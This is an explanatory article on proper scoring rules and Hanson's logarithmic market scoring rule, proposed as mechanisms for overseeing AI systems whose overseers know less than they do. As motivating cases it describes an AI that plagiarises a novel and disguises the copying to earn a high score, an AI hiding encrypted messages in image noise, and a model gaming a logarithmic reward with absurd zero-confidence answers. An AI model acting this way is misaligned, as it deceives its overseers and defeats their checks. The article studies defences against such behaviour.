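# Market scoring rules and AI prediction markets as oversight mechanisms

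## The overseer who knows less than the AI, and the idea of paying for predictions

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether something will happen, and the prices serve as forecasts. These markets normally need many traders. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the market scoring rule in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) to make them work with a few traders, or even one. Under this rule, anyone can change a shared probability estimate, and each person is paid according to how much their change improved it. AI safety researchers have since proposed using such markets, or training methods modelled on them, to oversee AI systems.

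An overseer is a person or AI system that judges an AI's work. The job is hard because the overseer may know less about the work than the AI does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this in 2016 as the informed oversight problem, and his standard example is plagiarism. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives a version in which a developer trains an AI to write original novels and rewards each one according to a human reader's score. The AI copies an existing book, changing it just enough that a text search won't find the original. The reader would notice the plagiarism at once if they compared the two books, but they don't know which book to compare.

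The reader in this story may be much cleverer than the AI. Christiano argues that such a reader could still miss the plagiarism, because copying a book is easier than finding out that someone copied it.

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, a reference page written for the site Arbital, puts the difficulty more exactly. The AI produces some work y and receives a reward B(y), which the overseer sets. The overseer cares about the work's true value, U(y). If the AI cannot foresee any error in B(y) as an estimate of U(y), then chasing the reward and doing good work come to the same thing. The plagiarist can foresee an error: it has grounds to expect a score that is too high.

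Two more of jessicat's examples show that such cases differ in kind. In one, an AI hands over part of a Sudoku solution, and the overseer can't tell whether it belongs to any complete solution. In the other, an AI draws pictures of cats and may have hidden an encrypted message in the faintest details of the image, where it looks like random noise to anyone without the key. A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that the Sudoku solver can prove its work good by showing the rest of the grid, so it is easy to give it a reason to do so. There is no short proof that a cat picture contains no hidden message. If it does contain one, the AI could prove it, but would be worse off for doing so. Plagiarism poses the same problem as the cat picture. The commenter asks how an overseer can draw out the arguments against a piece of work.

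Christiano himself suggested having the AI produce a report alongside the work. For the novel, the report might list the books that the story borrows from. Taylor and colleagues see two obstacles. The AI needs a reason to make the report informative even when that lowers the novel's score, and nobody knows what form of report would be open-ended enough to cover offences that the overseer has not thought of. They also distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight, where human feedback is too expensive. In informed oversight, feedback can be wrong even when it is cheap.

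The problem has become more pressing as AI systems take on research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that having AI agents do alignment research could persuade people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. One reason UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives is that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, which is Christiano's problem on a larger scale.

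### Paying for a stated probability

Suppose the developer puts a different question to some system that knows about the copying: how probable is it that this novel will turn out to be plagiarised? If the pay depends on the accuracy of the answer, then the knowledge is worth something to the system that has it. (It had better be a system other than the author, whose reward for the novel pulls the other way.)

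Paying forecasters the probability they gave to what actually happened rewards exaggeration. Under this scheme, someone who said 0.8 gets 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. A forecaster who really believes 0.8 can expect to earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by reporting it honestly, but 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss this scheme as the linear score and reject it despite its intuitive appeal.

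A proper scoring rule is a payment for a stated probability that is highest in expectation when the forecaster states what they believe. If every other statement does strictly worse, the rule is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, which also contains the best-known example, the logarithmic score. It pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says r gets ln r if the event occurs and ln(1 − r) if it does not. With a belief of 0.8, the expected score is

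$$0.8\,\ln r + 0.2\,\ln(1-r).$$

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score for a believer in 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.592 |
| 0.80 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.500 |
| 0.95 | −0.051 | −2.996 | −0.640 |

Compared with an honest report, a cautious report of 0.6 lowers the score by about 0.09 on average, and an overconfident report of 0.95 lowers it by about 0.14. The overconfident report scores better than the honest one four times out of five, but the loss in the remaining case outweighs those gains.

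The same holds for any belief p. Write E(r) for the expected score from saying r and differentiate:

$$E(r) = p\ln r + (1-p)\ln(1-r), \qquad E'(r) = \frac{p}{r}-\frac{1-p}{1-r} = \frac{p-r}{r(1-r)}.$$

The slope is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the expected score has a single peak, at r = p.

Every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no questions corresponds to a convex curve. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) gives the argument in a few lines. The curve G(p) shows what an honest forecaster expects to earn at each belief p. For any fixed statement r, the expected payment is a straight line in p, because it is an average of two fixed payments weighted by the probabilities of yes and no. This line meets the curve at p = r, where the statement is honest. If G is convex (it curves upward), the line is a tangent and never rises above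 the curve, so no forecaster expects to gain by stating a probability they don't believe. Conversely, any convex curve yields a proper scoring rule, and the payments for stating r are the heights of the tangent at p = 1 if the answer is yes and at p = 0 if it is no.

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules. The main rival to the logarithmic rule is the quadratic or Brier score, from 1950, which penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Hanson argues that only the logarithmic rule can both reward a forecaster and measure performance by the standard statistical methods based on likelihood. Its scores are never positive, but a sponsor can turn them into payments by adding a constant and multiplying by a scale factor, which doesn't change the incentive to report honestly. Adding ln 2, about 0.693, is enough to make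 a yes-or-no question worth answering. An honest forecaster with no idea either way then expects zero, and one who believes the probability is 0.8 expects 0.19. This assumes that forecasters care only about the average payment. A risk-averse forecaster may report a probability closer to 0.5, and economists have devised corrections, such as paying in lottery tickets.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens loses an infinite amount. This matters when the forecaster is an AI, because its score is used as a training reward, a number that the training process adjusts the model to increase. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer questions and state its confidence, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus a proper score for the confidence. They proved that the combination works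 with the Brier score and fails with the logarithmic one. Suppose the model's best answer has an even chance of being right. Under the logarithmic score, giving that answer with honest confidence earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero earns exactly zero, so the model does better by giving the absurd answer. Under the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, which is more than the absurd answer earns. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) describes a method that uses a logarithmic reward, but there the model rates an answer it has already given, so it can't switch to an absurd one.

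Damani and colleagues found that the Brier reward greatly reduced the model's calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, ordinary training for correctness left an error of 0.37. The combined reward reduced it to 0.03 and hardly changed accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On unfamiliar sets of questions the improvement was smaller, from 0.46 to 0.21. This is decent evidence that scoring rules affect a language model roughly as the theory predicts they would affect a person, though the model was small and the researchers had an answer key for every question.

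### A share that pays 1

Prediction markets produce a probability differently, through trading. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a contract that pays 1 dollar if avian flu is confirmed in the United States before 31 March 2011, and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 30 cents, traders who put the probability at 0.45 would buy, because by their own estimate they gain 15 cents per share on average. Traders who put it at 0.20 would sell, because they expect a payout of only 20 cents. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the two balance, which is why people often read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%.

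A market settles when someone declares the outcome and the traders receive their money. Before then, the price moves because traders know different things. A microbiologist with a suspicious culture on the bench has a private signal, which is information the other traders lack. When she buys, the price rises, and everyone watching learns that somebody has reason to think flu is more likely, though they never see the culture.

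Economists disagree about how literally to take the price as a probability. Charles Manski objected that theory gave little support for doing so. In his example, traders stake everything they own whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer with 1 dollar can buy three shares, but a seller with 1 dollar can cover only one and a half, because each share risks 67 cents. The market therefore balances only if there are two sellers for every buyer. The price shows only that a third of the traders put the probability above 0.33 and the rest put it below, so their average belief could be anywhere from about 0.11 to about 0.56. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real people don't bet like that. If traders stake more as the gap between price and belief grows, in the way one common model of risk aversion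 implies, the price equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other plausible attitudes to risk, they found that the price typically differs from the average belief by about a percentage point when beliefs are moderately spread, and by more near 0 and 1.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz seem to have the stronger argument, with the reservation about extreme prices. A price of 40 cents deserves more trust as a probability than a price of 4 cents. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million trades on Polymarket, a large online prediction market. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, and purchases at 90 cents or above earned 0.83 cents per dollar. The loss on cheap shares is statistically uncertain, however, and it becomes a gain of 4.1 cents when the calculation gives equal weight to each event instead of each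 dollar.

A worse problem for oversight is the thin market, which has too few traders or too little money at stake for its price to carry much information. Thinness also discourages new offers. *Issues In Information Market Design* explains that a trader whose offer sits unaccepted stands to lose if public news goes against it and gains nothing if the news goes the other way, so traders don't post offers that nobody is likely to take soon. Hanson's extreme case is a question on which one person knows something and everyone else knows that they know nothing. An ordinary market cannot get that person's information, because nobody will take the other side of the bet. The informed oversight problem has the same structure, with the plagiarising AI as the one person who knows something and its readers as everyone else.

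### Many forecasters, and no fact to settle on

A scoring rule works well with one expert, since the sponsor pays and nobody needs to take the other side, but combining reports from several experts is harder. Suppose that two AI systems examine the novel and each reports a probability of 0.8 that it is plagiarised. If both noticed the same suspicious chapter, the combined estimate should stay at 0.8. If each started from even odds and they found independent clues, their odds of 4 to 1 should be multiplied to give 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. Averaging gives 0.8 in both cases, and the reports alone can't distinguish them because a probability doesn't include the evidence behind it. Statisticians have looked for a general formula for merging such reports, but the results that Hanson cites are mostly discouraging. Any two of three reasonable-looking requirements force the merged estimate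 to be a copy of one expert's. A market copes better because traders see the price and respond to each other before settlement. An overseer would want a mechanism that acts as a scoring rule for one forecaster and as a market for many. Hanson designed the market scoring rule, and its logarithmic version, the LMSR, to do this.

The other, more basic difficulty is that every payment described so far depends on a fact that can be checked. Hanson assumes that someone can eventually verify the answer "with little controversy". Chen and Pennock likewise confine prediction markets to clear, objective outcomes, such as the winner of an election, and exclude questions such as the quality of a film. One way around this is peer prediction, which scores each person's report against other people's reports. But it needs several people whose information overlaps, so it doesn't work when only one AI knows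 of a flaw.

Much of what an overseer has to decide resembles the film more than the election. The AI either copied its novel or didn't, but perhaps nobody will ever find the source. Whether a research plan is good may have no answer beyond what a careful judge would think of it. Forecasts on such questions have to be settled by the overseer's verdict, which is the judgment the overseer eventually gives after whatever study and evidence the procedure allows. The forecaster is then paid for predicting that verdict, even when it is wrong. A system that knows the novel is stolen, and also knows that the overseer will never find the original, maximises its pay by forecasting a verdict of "original".

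The AI proposals treat the overseer's verdict as the outcome and reward AI systems for predicting it. They add a way for those systems to show the overseer new facts before the verdict, in the hope that the reward will lead the systems to reveal what the overseer doesn't know.

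## How the logarithmic market scoring rule works

Hanson wanted to avoid both thin markets and the conflicting reports that separate scoring rules produce. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, first circulated in 2002, Hanson (2007) also argues that betting markets seem irrational for most people to join, however many traders there are. Traders who care only about money can win only what other traders lose. Anyone who offers a bet may know something, so a sensible person should turn it down, and if everyone is sensible, nobody trades.

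A sponsor's money removes that obstacle because it lets traders gain as a group. The sponsor must still distribute the money so that a crowd costs no more than one expert and produces a single forecast.

### Paying off the previous trader

A market scoring rule keeps one public estimate. Anyone can replace it with a new one at any time, on one condition. At settlement they receive the score of their own estimate, and they pay the score of the estimate they replaced. If the old estimate is $r_{t-1}$, the new one is $r_t$ and outcome $i$ occurs, the trader's payment is

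$$s_i(r_t) - s_i(r_{t-1}),$$

where $s$ can be any proper scoring rule. The LMSR uses the logarithmic score multiplied by a number $b$, so the payment is $b\ln(r_{t,i}/r_{t-1,i})$. The liquidity parameter $b$ sets the size of the stakes.

The trader can't change the estimate that was there before, so the second term is a fixed amount from her point of view. She does best by maximising the first term, which means stating what she believes, as under an ordinary scoring rule. Hanson compares her to a forecaster who has filed the wrong report by mistake and gets a chance to correct it before it becomes official. (This is the reasoning of a myopic trader. One who plans several trades ahead may have reasons to hold back.)

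In the example of the novel that may be plagiarised, the sponsor sets b = 100 and an opening estimate of 0.5. Three traders then change the estimate in turn.

| Trader | Change in the estimate | Payment if plagiarised | Payment if original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 to 0.80 | +47.0 | −91.6 |
| Second | 0.80 to 0.60 | −28.8 | +69.3 |
| Third | 0.60 to 0.70 | +15.4 | −28.8 |
| All three | 0.50 to 0.70 | +33.6 | −51.1 |

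The last row is what a single trader would have received for moving the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 in one step. In the sum of the payments, every estimate except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[s_i(r_t)-s_i(r_{t-1})\bigr] = s_i(r_T)-s_i(r_0).$$

For a given outcome, the amount the sponsor pays therefore depends only on the first and last estimates, not on the number of traders. If the novel turns out to be original, the sponsor collects 51.1, because the traders as a group made the estimate less accurate.

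The formula also limits what the sponsor can lose. Suppose there are $n$ possible outcomes and the sponsor starts by giving each of them probability $1/n$. If outcome $i$ occurs, the sponsor pays

$$b\ln r_{T,i} - b\ln\tfrac{1}{n} = b\ln r_{T,i} + b\ln n \le b\ln n,$$

because no probability exceeds 1 and its logarithm is therefore never positive. For a yes-or-no question with b = 100, the limit is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. The sponsor pays close to this amount only when the final estimate is nearly certain and correct, which is presumably what the sponsor wanted to buy.

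A uniform start minimises the sponsor's worst-case loss, but it may not minimise her expected loss. Hanson advises the sponsor to open at her own beliefs. Her expected loss is then at most $b$ times the entropy of those beliefs, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, which measures how uncertain she is. A sponsor who thinks there is a 10% chance of plagiarism, and who opens the estimate there, expects to lose at most 32.5. If she opened at 0.5 and the traders found out the truth, she would lose 69.3 whatever the truth was. However, opening at 10% exposes her to a much larger loss of 230.3 if the novel is plagiarised and the traders discover it.

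### The same rule as a seller of shares

Most prediction markets deal in shares, and the LMSR can do so too. It then takes the form of an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a posted price. There is one kind of share for each outcome, and it pays 1 if that outcome occurs. Write $q_i$ for the number of shares of outcome $i$ that traders hold, and $q$ for the whole list of these numbers. The program keeps track of a cost function,

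$$C(q) = b\ln\sum_j e^{q_j/b}.$$

A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from $q$ to $q'$ pays $C(q')-C(q)$. If that amount is negative, she is selling and receives money. The price of a very small purchase is the slope of the cost function:

$$p_i(q) = \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i} = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}.$$

These prices are always positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. If they added up to less than 1, a trader could buy one share of every outcome and make a guaranteed profit.

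Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, set the two forms side by side and state that they pay a trader the same amount in every outcome. For the logarithmic rule the proof takes two steps. Take the logarithm of the price formula and multiply by $b$:

$$b\ln p_i(q) = q_i - C(q).$$

Now write the same equation for the holdings after the trade, and subtract:

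$$b\ln\frac{p_i(q')}{p_i(q)} = (q'_i-q_i) - \bigl[C(q')-C(q)\bigr].$$

The left side is the payment under the market scoring rule. The first term on the right is what the trader's new shares pay if outcome $i$ occurs, and the bracketed term is what she paid for them. The two sides are equal for every outcome and for trades of any size. A trader can also reach any set of nonzero prices by buying or selling until each $q_i$ equals $b\ln p_i$ plus a constant, so both forms allow the same moves. Other scoring rules also have a market-maker form, and *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) gives the equations for the conversion.

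The first trade in the example shows how this works in practice. At the start nobody holds any shares, so both prices are 0.5. The first trader wants to raise the price of a "plagiarised" share to 0.8. After she has bought $q$ of them, the price is

$$\frac{e^{q/100}}{e^{q/100}+1},$$

which reaches 0.8 when $e^{q/100}=4$. She therefore needs $q = 100\ln 4 = 138.6$ shares. Their cost is

$$100\ln(4+1) - 100\ln(1+1) = 100\ln 2.5 = 91.6.$$

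The first share costs about 50 cents, the last about 80 cents, and the average is 66 cents. If the novel is plagiarised, the shares pay 138.6 and she gains 138.6 − 91.6 = 47.0. If it is original, they pay nothing and she loses 91.6. These figures are in the first row of the table.

In the share form, buying one share raises the price by roughly $p(1-p)/b$, or 0.0025 when $b = 100$ and the price is 0.5. In Wang and Yu's example of a market on whether a hurricane will make landfall in Florida, $b = 1$ and the first share moves the price from 0.50 to 0.73. A small $b$ lets a trader with little money move the price a long way. A large $b$ makes prices steadier and rewards bigger, which matters if information takes effort or money to find, but the sponsor's worst loss grows in proportion to $b$.

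The LMSR price formula also appears in machine learning, in the Weighted Majority algorithm. The algorithm combines the advice of several experts, giving each a weight that shrinks exponentially as the expert's errors accumulate. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) matches each outcome in the market to an expert, and each purchase of its shares to a reduction in that expert's error. The algorithm's weights then equal the LMSR prices, and a large $b$ corresponds to a slow rate of learning. The paper uses the known limit on the algorithm's errors to recover the $b\ln n$ limit on the sponsor's loss. Chen and Vaughan extended the match to all markets with convex cost functions, and suggest that it helps explain why such markets produce accurate forecasts. That seems partly right, but the guarantee covers only how well prices follow the trades, and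 would hold even if the traders knew nothing.

### What a correction is worth

Suppose the first trader really believes that the probability of plagiarism is 0.8. This is what she can expect from stopping at different prices.

| Final price | Shares bought | Cost | Gain if plagiarised | Gain if original | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | −51.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | −91.6 | 19.3 |
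| 0.90 | 219.7 | 160.9 | 58.8 | −160.9 | 14.8 |

She estimates that a share is worth 80 cents. If she stops buying when the price reaches 0.7, she passes up shares that cost less than her estimate, and if she keeps buying until it reaches 0.9, she buys some that cost more.

Her best expected gain has a general formula. A trader with beliefs $p$ who finds the estimate at $r$ and moves it to $p$ expects

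$$\sum_i p_i\, b\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i} = b\,D(p\,\|\,r).$$

The quantity $D(p\,\|\,r)=\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/r_i)$ is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the belief $p$ and the price $r$. It measures how far the belief is from the price, and is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. In the example it is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.193, and multiplying by b = 100 gives 19.3.

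So a trader with nothing to add to the current price expects to earn nothing by changing it. A trader who wrongly believes the price should change expects a profit but loses money on average. For example, if the chance of plagiarism is really 50%, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8 loses 22.3 on average, and the next trader who knows the true chance can expect to earn the same amount by moving it back.

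Relative entropy gives a one-point change more weight near zero than near one half. With b = 100, a trader who correctly raises a price from 0.50 to 0.51 expects to earn 0.02, while one who correctly raises it from 0.01 to 0.02 expects to earn 0.39, about twenty times as much. This suits a sponsor who worries about rare failures, since doubling a small risk usually matters more than adding a point to an even chance.

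Near zero, though, a trader risks far more by lowering the price than by raising it. Hanson requires traders to show that they can cover their worst loss, since otherwise they could bet on terms of "heads I win, tails I'm bankrupt". The trader who raises the price from 0.01 to 0.02 risks only 1.0. A trader who believes the right price is 0.001 expects to earn 0.67 by lowering it from 0.01 to that level, but she has to put up 230.3. Traders with limited funds may well leave such a price where it is, which is another reason to distrust prices close to 0 or 1. The rule does not allow a price of exactly zero, since no trader could cover an infinite loss.

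### Bets that depend on something else

Everything so far would work in much the same way with the quadratic score. The main reason to prefer the logarithmic score is how it behaves when one market covers several related questions.

People often know how two things are connected without knowing much about either. Suppose a market covers rain on Monday and rain on Tuesday, with all four combinations at 0.25. A meteorologist has no special knowledge about Monday, but she believes that if it rains on Monday, the chance of rain on Tuesday is 0.8 rather than the market's 0.5. She wants a bet that neither wins nor loses her money if Monday is dry. The next table gives the probabilities after she makes that bet under each rule.

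| Outcome | Before | After, logarithmic | After, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on both days | 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.368 |
| Rain on Monday only | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| Rain on Tuesday only | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| No rain | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| Rain on Monday (first two rows) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Under both rules, her trade raises the market's probability of rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday to 0.8. But under the quadratic rule, it also lowers the probability of rain on Monday from 0.50 to 0.46, though she took no position on Monday's weather and knows nothing about it.

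The rules differ because the logarithmic score in any outcome depends only on the probability of that outcome, while the quadratic score also subtracts the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, if the trader's payment in an outcome is zero, then $b\ln(r'_i/r_i)=0$, so the probability of that outcome hasn't changed. Under the quadratic rule, the meteorologist's bet makes the distribution more uneven and increases the sum of squares, which would cost her money on a dry Monday. To keep her payment there at zero, she has to raise the probability of a dry Monday.

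Hanson proved that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on A given B doesn't change the probability of B. It also doesn't change the probability of any third event C given that B fails, or given B with or without A. He also proved that when there are at least three possible outcomes, no other market scoring rule always keeps the probability of B fixed. A bet under the logarithmic rule therefore also preserves some independence relations. If the market's estimates imply that Monday's weather gives no further information about Wednesday's once Tuesday's is known, this remains true after the meteorologist's bet. Specialists can therefore work on their own part of a large set of questions without disrupting the parts that others understand better.

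Covering every combination of answers doesn't cost the sponsor more. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations. With b = 100, one market on all of them has a worst loss of 100 × ln 1,024 = 693, the same as ten separate markets at 69.3 each. If the sponsor opens at her own beliefs and thinks the questions are related, the joint market has a lower expected cost, because the joint entropy of related questions is less than the sum of their separate entropies.

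The worst loss grows without limit as a single question is divided more finely. At b = 100, it is 248 for a market on the month in which something will happen, which has 12 outcomes, and 590 if traders can name the exact day of the year. Wang and Yu describe a remedy that runs a separate LMSR for each level of detail, with a smaller $b$ at the finer levels, and has a program trade between them to keep their prices consistent. If $b$ shrinks fast enough, the total loss stays below a fixed amount.

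### When there are too many combinations

The harder limit is computing power. To quote an exact LMSR price, the program has to add up a term for every possible combination of answers. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations, and in 2003 Hanson put the limit of this direct method at about that number. A market that covers which party wins each of the 50 American states has about a million times as many combinations.

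A cleverer method of addition is unlikely to solve this, because Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved that exact LMSR pricing is #P-hard, even when traders can bet only on pairs of events (such as "A or B"). A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. A fast general method for exact pricing would also give a fast method for every problem in the class NP, including thousands for which nobody has found one.

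Their proof uses a market to solve a counting problem. There are $N$ yes-or-no events and $k$ conditions, each of the form "this event or that one", where either can also be an event not happening. The problem is to count the combinations of outcomes that satisfy all $k$ conditions. For each condition, a trader buys $b\ln(2^N)$ shares that pay if it holds, which multiplies the term for every combination that satisfies it by $2^N$. At the end, a combination that satisfies every condition has a term of $2^{kN}$, while any other has a term of at most $2^{(k-1)N}$. There are only $2^N$ combinations, so if at least one satisfies every condition, the terms for those that don't add up to less than $2^{kN}$. In that case, dividing the total of all the terms by $2^{kN}$ and rounding down gives the count. The trader can work out the total from the prices posted along the way, so anyone who could compute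 those prices quickly could also do the counting quickly.

LMSR prices can be hard to compute because the market maker promises to quote a price on every bet. In a market on the order in which horses finish a race, exact prices are #P-hard to compute even if traders can bet only that a given horse finishes in a given position. Without a market maker, a computer can efficiently match buyers and sellers of the same bets, but a lone trader with information may find nobody to trade with. Replacing the logarithmic score doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a family of other market makers.

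Some kinds of bet remain easy to price. If the outcome is a number or a date and traders bet on ranges, Wang and Yu give a method whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Prices for general combinations can be approximated, but Hanson warned that this could turn the sponsor into a "money pump". If the errors follow a pattern, a trader who spots it can repeatedly buy a bet at one price and sell an equivalent combination at a higher one. The $b\ln n$ limit doesn't protect the sponsor from this, because its proof assumes exact prices. Hanson preferred to run several overlapping markets, each small or simple enough to price exactly. Traders can profit when these markets' prices disagree, but the total subsidy limits how much they can take.

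He also proposed using Bayes nets, which are diagrams that link each question directly to only a few others, so that a computer stores only these links instead of every combination. The logarithmic rule suits them because a bet among linked questions doesn't disturb the independence that the rest of the diagram relies on. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues describe a forecasting site that used this method, DAGGRE, in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*. It ran this way from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions on foreign events open at a time and about 300 users a month. DAGGRE is good evidence that the computing is manageable when the links are sparse. It is weaker evidence about the incentives, because the site did not pay users for performance.

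### Laboratory tests

*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) compared the accuracy of combinatorial markets with that of several alternatives. Each subject received different information about a set of yes-or-no variables, only some of which were related. In one setting, three subjects dealt with three variables, which have 8 possible combinations. In the other, six subjects dealt with eight variables, which have 256 combinations, which made the market thin by design. The researchers tested simple markets on single variables and two combinatorial markets: a call market, which collects orders and matches them all at once, and a market maker. They also tested individuals who worked alone under a scoring rule, and two ways of merging their reports.

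In *The Policy Analysis Market*, Polk, Hanson and colleagues reported such a comparison among groups of students at the California Institute of Technology. Both the call market and the market maker, which was the first working version of Hanson's design, outperformed a market that allowed bets only on single events. Hanson later wrote in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that laboratory experiments had confirmed the approach was feasible and accurate, and that it was easy to implement for up to millions of forecasts.

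This result is encouraging, but Polk and colleagues gave no figures, and they were developing the market for the American defence research agency DARPA. It is also better evidence for combinatorial betting than for the LMSR in particular, because the call market beat the simple market too, without a scoring rule or a sponsor standing ready to trade. Both winning markets let traders express conditional knowledge. The developers chose the market maker for the planned market partly because it can function with any number of traders. They thought that even 10,000 traders would make a thin market, because there were so many possible conditional bets on the Middle East.

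## When trading reveals what the traders know

A market maker can keep a market open for any number of traders, but an overseer also needs the final price to reflect what those traders know. Here is the usual argument that it will.

The sponsor opens a market at 0.5, with b = 100, on whether a novel is plagiarised. Alice and Bob have each run a different check on the novel. Each check is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Alice's check comes back suspicious, so she puts the probability of plagiarism at 0.8 and moves the price there. Bob knows how accurate her check is, so he can infer its result from the new price. If his own check was also suspicious, he multiplies the two odds of 4 to 1 to get 16 to 1 and moves the price to 0.94. If his check was clean, the two results cancel and he moves the price back to 0.5. Either way, the price ends where someone who had seen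 both results would put it. With more traders the process takes longer, but each move reveals another signal until all of them have been revealed.

Each step rests on assumptions. For Alice to move the price all the way to her own belief, she must care only about her average payment, have enough money for the trade and ignore any later trades. To infer her signal from the price, Bob needs to know the opening odds, the accuracy of her check and how she trades, and her different possible signals must lead to different prices. Economists usually assume that all traders start from the same probabilities and that everyone knows this. The last step assumes that once nobody wants to move the price, it is the price that all the signals together would justify. This can fail even when the other steps hold.

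### Two coins

Suppose that Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and see only their own, and that a contract pays 1 if the coins differ. Whichever side Alice sees, the probability that Bob's coin differs is 0.5, and Bob is in the same position. The price opens at 0.5, so neither has a reason to move it. Alice learns nothing from Bob's inaction, since he would have done nothing whichever side his coin showed. The price stays at 0.5 permanently, even though the two of them together know the answer and each knows that 0.5 must be wrong. The sponsor's subsidy doesn't help, because a trader would earn 69.3 by moving the price to the correct end, but neither knows which end that is.

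Encryption can have the same structure. In the simplest unbreakable cipher, each bit of the message is 1 if the corresponding bits of the coded text and the key differ, and 0 if they agree. If one AI system has only the coded text and another has only the key, a market on the message's contents will stay at its opening price.

Conitzer, in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, points out that the coin example balances on a knife edge. Suppose that Bob's coin lands heads 51% of the time. If Alice sees tails, she now thinks it slightly more likely than not that the coins differ, and she raises the price to 0.51. If she sees heads, she lowers it to 0.49. Bob can tell from the direction of the move what she saw, and he takes the price to 0 or 1. (For simplicity, the figures here let a trader who is certain go all the way.)

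So a tiny asymmetry is enough if Alice makes a trade that is worth almost nothing to her. With b = 100, she can expect to earn 0.02 from it, and Bob can then expect to earn 69.3.

### Separable contracts

The two-coin contract fails because its value depends on the signals in a way that can hide from every trader at once. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, gives the exact condition, adapting earlier work by DeMarzo and Skiadas. Let a state ω be a complete list of what all the traders have seen, and let X(ω) be the value of the contract in that state. The contract is non-separable if there is some probability distribution P over the states, and some price v, such that

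$$E_P[X \mid \text{trader } i\text{'s signal}] = v$$

for every trader and every signal that P allows, while X(ω) differs from v in at least one state that P allows. In other words, everyone agrees on the price v, and v may be wrong. If no such P and v exist, the contract is separable.

A contract that pays only if both coins land heads is separable. Suppose everyone were stuck at some price v. If Alice's coin can land tails, she knows the contract is worthless when she sees tails, so v must be 0. She must then also expect 0 after seeing heads, so two heads cannot happen and 0 is the right price. The same is true if Bob's coin can land tails. If neither coin can land tails, the contract is sure to pay, and the right price is 1.

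Ostrovsky shows that a contract is separable if it pays in exactly one state, or if its value rises with a weighted sum of the traders' signals. The contract in the plagiarism example meets the second condition, because the right price is 0.06 if neither check came back suspicious, 0.5 if one did and 0.94 if both did. When only one trader has any information, every contract is separable.

Ostrovsky's main theorem covers traders who plan ahead as well as myopic ones. If the contract is separable, the price converges to the value justified by the traders' pooled signals in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no trader can gain by changing strategy alone). This holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, any opening price and any shared initial beliefs. If the contract is non-separable, then for some initial beliefs there is an equilibrium in which the price does not converge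 to that value.

The proof follows an imaginary outsider who knows the traders' strategies, has no signal of her own and updates her beliefs after each trade. Her current belief is always her best forecast of her next one, and a bounded sequence with that property must converge. Suppose her beliefs converge while she still thinks two different values are possible. Because the contract is separable, some trader's signal then gives an expectation different from the price, and that trader could profit by moving the price. This profit doesn't shrink to zero as trading continues, so a trader who never took it would not be maximising their payment. The outsider must therefore become certain of the value, and since her beliefs are right on average, she must be certain of the correct one. The price must converge to that value too, because otherwise even the outsider could profit by trading.

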